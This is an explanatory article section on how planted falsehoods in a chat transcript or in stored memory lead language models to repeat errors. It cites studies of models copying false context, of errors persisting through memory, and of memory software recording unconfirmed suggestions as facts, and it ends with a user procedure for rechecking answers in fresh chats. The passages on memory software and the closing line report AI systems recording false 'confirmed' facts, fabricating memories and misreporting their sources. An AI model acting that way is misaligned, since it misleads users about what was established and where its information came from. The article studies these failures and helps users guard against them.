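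Comparing model designs is another way to separate the effect of the transcript from missing knowledge. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which learned from the same text but carry information forward in a compressed state. They hid a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, in a 31-line text and then asked about that fact. At 2.8 billion weights, Pythia repeated the falsehood 95.5 percent of the time and Mamba 76.3 percent. But when the researchers asked 200 obscure questions with no misleading text, each model got only three right.

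Replacing attention made the models less likely to copy a falsehood but gave them no new information. This isn't clearly an improvement, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the text, so a model that copied the false statement was following the user's instructions.

### How memory can carry an error into a new chat

A new chat is a fresh start only if nothing carries over from the old one. Memory features often put everything they have stored about the user into the system prompt of each new session. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether these memories cause harm by affecting unrelated tasks or making the model more inclined to agree with the user.

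Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how an error travels through such a system. They built 144 conversations and replaced one reply with either a correct version or a version that differed only in a single false claim. That claim could reach later replies if the software saved it to memory or if the user's next question took it for granted. The researchers opened and closed these two routes separately, which gave four versions of each conversation. The effect of memory alone is

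P(error later | false claim in memory only) − P(error later | no false claim)

and the effect of the user's question has the same form. The influence of an error generally faded as the conversation went on, but errors in memory lasted longer than errors in the question. Some had disappeared from the model's ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about the claim directly.

The researchers then found that correcting the questions removed 27.5 percent of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2 percent, and doing both removed 98.3 percent. The separate reductions add up to 97.7 percent, so the two sources of error seem to have acted mostly independently. The researchers planted these errors in small models, and the percentages may differ in commercial products. Still, the results suggest that rewording a question while leaving memory on fixes the smaller part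 of the problem.

Memory software can also record a suggestion as a fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the software stored a proposal the user had never acknowledged, it marked the proposal as confirmed 86 to 100 percent of the time. For example, if an assistant suggested a date for a trip and the user changed the subject, the software might record that the user was traveling that day. *MemGuard* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models fabricated information when writing memories and also when later retrieving and reasoning about them.

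### How to check a doubtful answer

Suppose a chatbot says late in a long chat that a footbridge opened in 1911, and the user doubts it. The evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Open a new chat with the same model and turn memory off.
2. Ask the question neutrally and leave out the doubtful claim. "When did the Millbrook footbridge open?" is better than "Did the Millbrook footbridge open in 1911?", which puts the date back into the transcript. Add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.
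3. If the question depends on earlier turns, include only the details that matter and that you have checked. Do not paste in the old chat or ask the model to summarize it.
4. Ask the same question in at least two more new chats, not again in the same one.
5. Find a source outside the chat and read the passage that supports the answer.

The pattern of answers gives some indication of what went wrong.

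| Answers in the new chats | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They agree with each other but not with the old chat | The old transcript influenced the answer |
| They agree with each other and with the old chat | The transcript made little difference; the model either knows the fact or has learned a falsehood |
| They differ from each other | The model is guessing |
| The model mostly says it doesn't know | The model lacks the fact, and the old transcript may have made it less likely to decline |

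Three new chats are too few to be sure of any of these, and the wording of the question may have changed as well as the history. If all the new answers are 1894, the user has a good reason to distrust 1911 but still needs to confirm 1894.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model knows the answer to 50 percent of a certain kind of question and has learned a falsehood for another 10 percent. In both cases, it gives the answer it learned 95 percent of the time. For the remaining 40 percent, it picks at random from five possible answers, one of which is right. A single answer is then right with probability

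0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.555

If three new chats all give the same answer, the chance that it is right rises to about 81 percent, because guesses rarely agree three times. More chats can raise it to at most 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent, because the model repeats the falsehoods it has learned as consistently as the facts, and telling them apart requires a source outside the model.

A new chat uses the same model weights, so it cannot supply a fact the model never learned in training. Web search can provide the missing information, but a better answer may then come from the search rather than from leaving out the old transcript. The user still has to open the source, because models with web search often misreport their sources.
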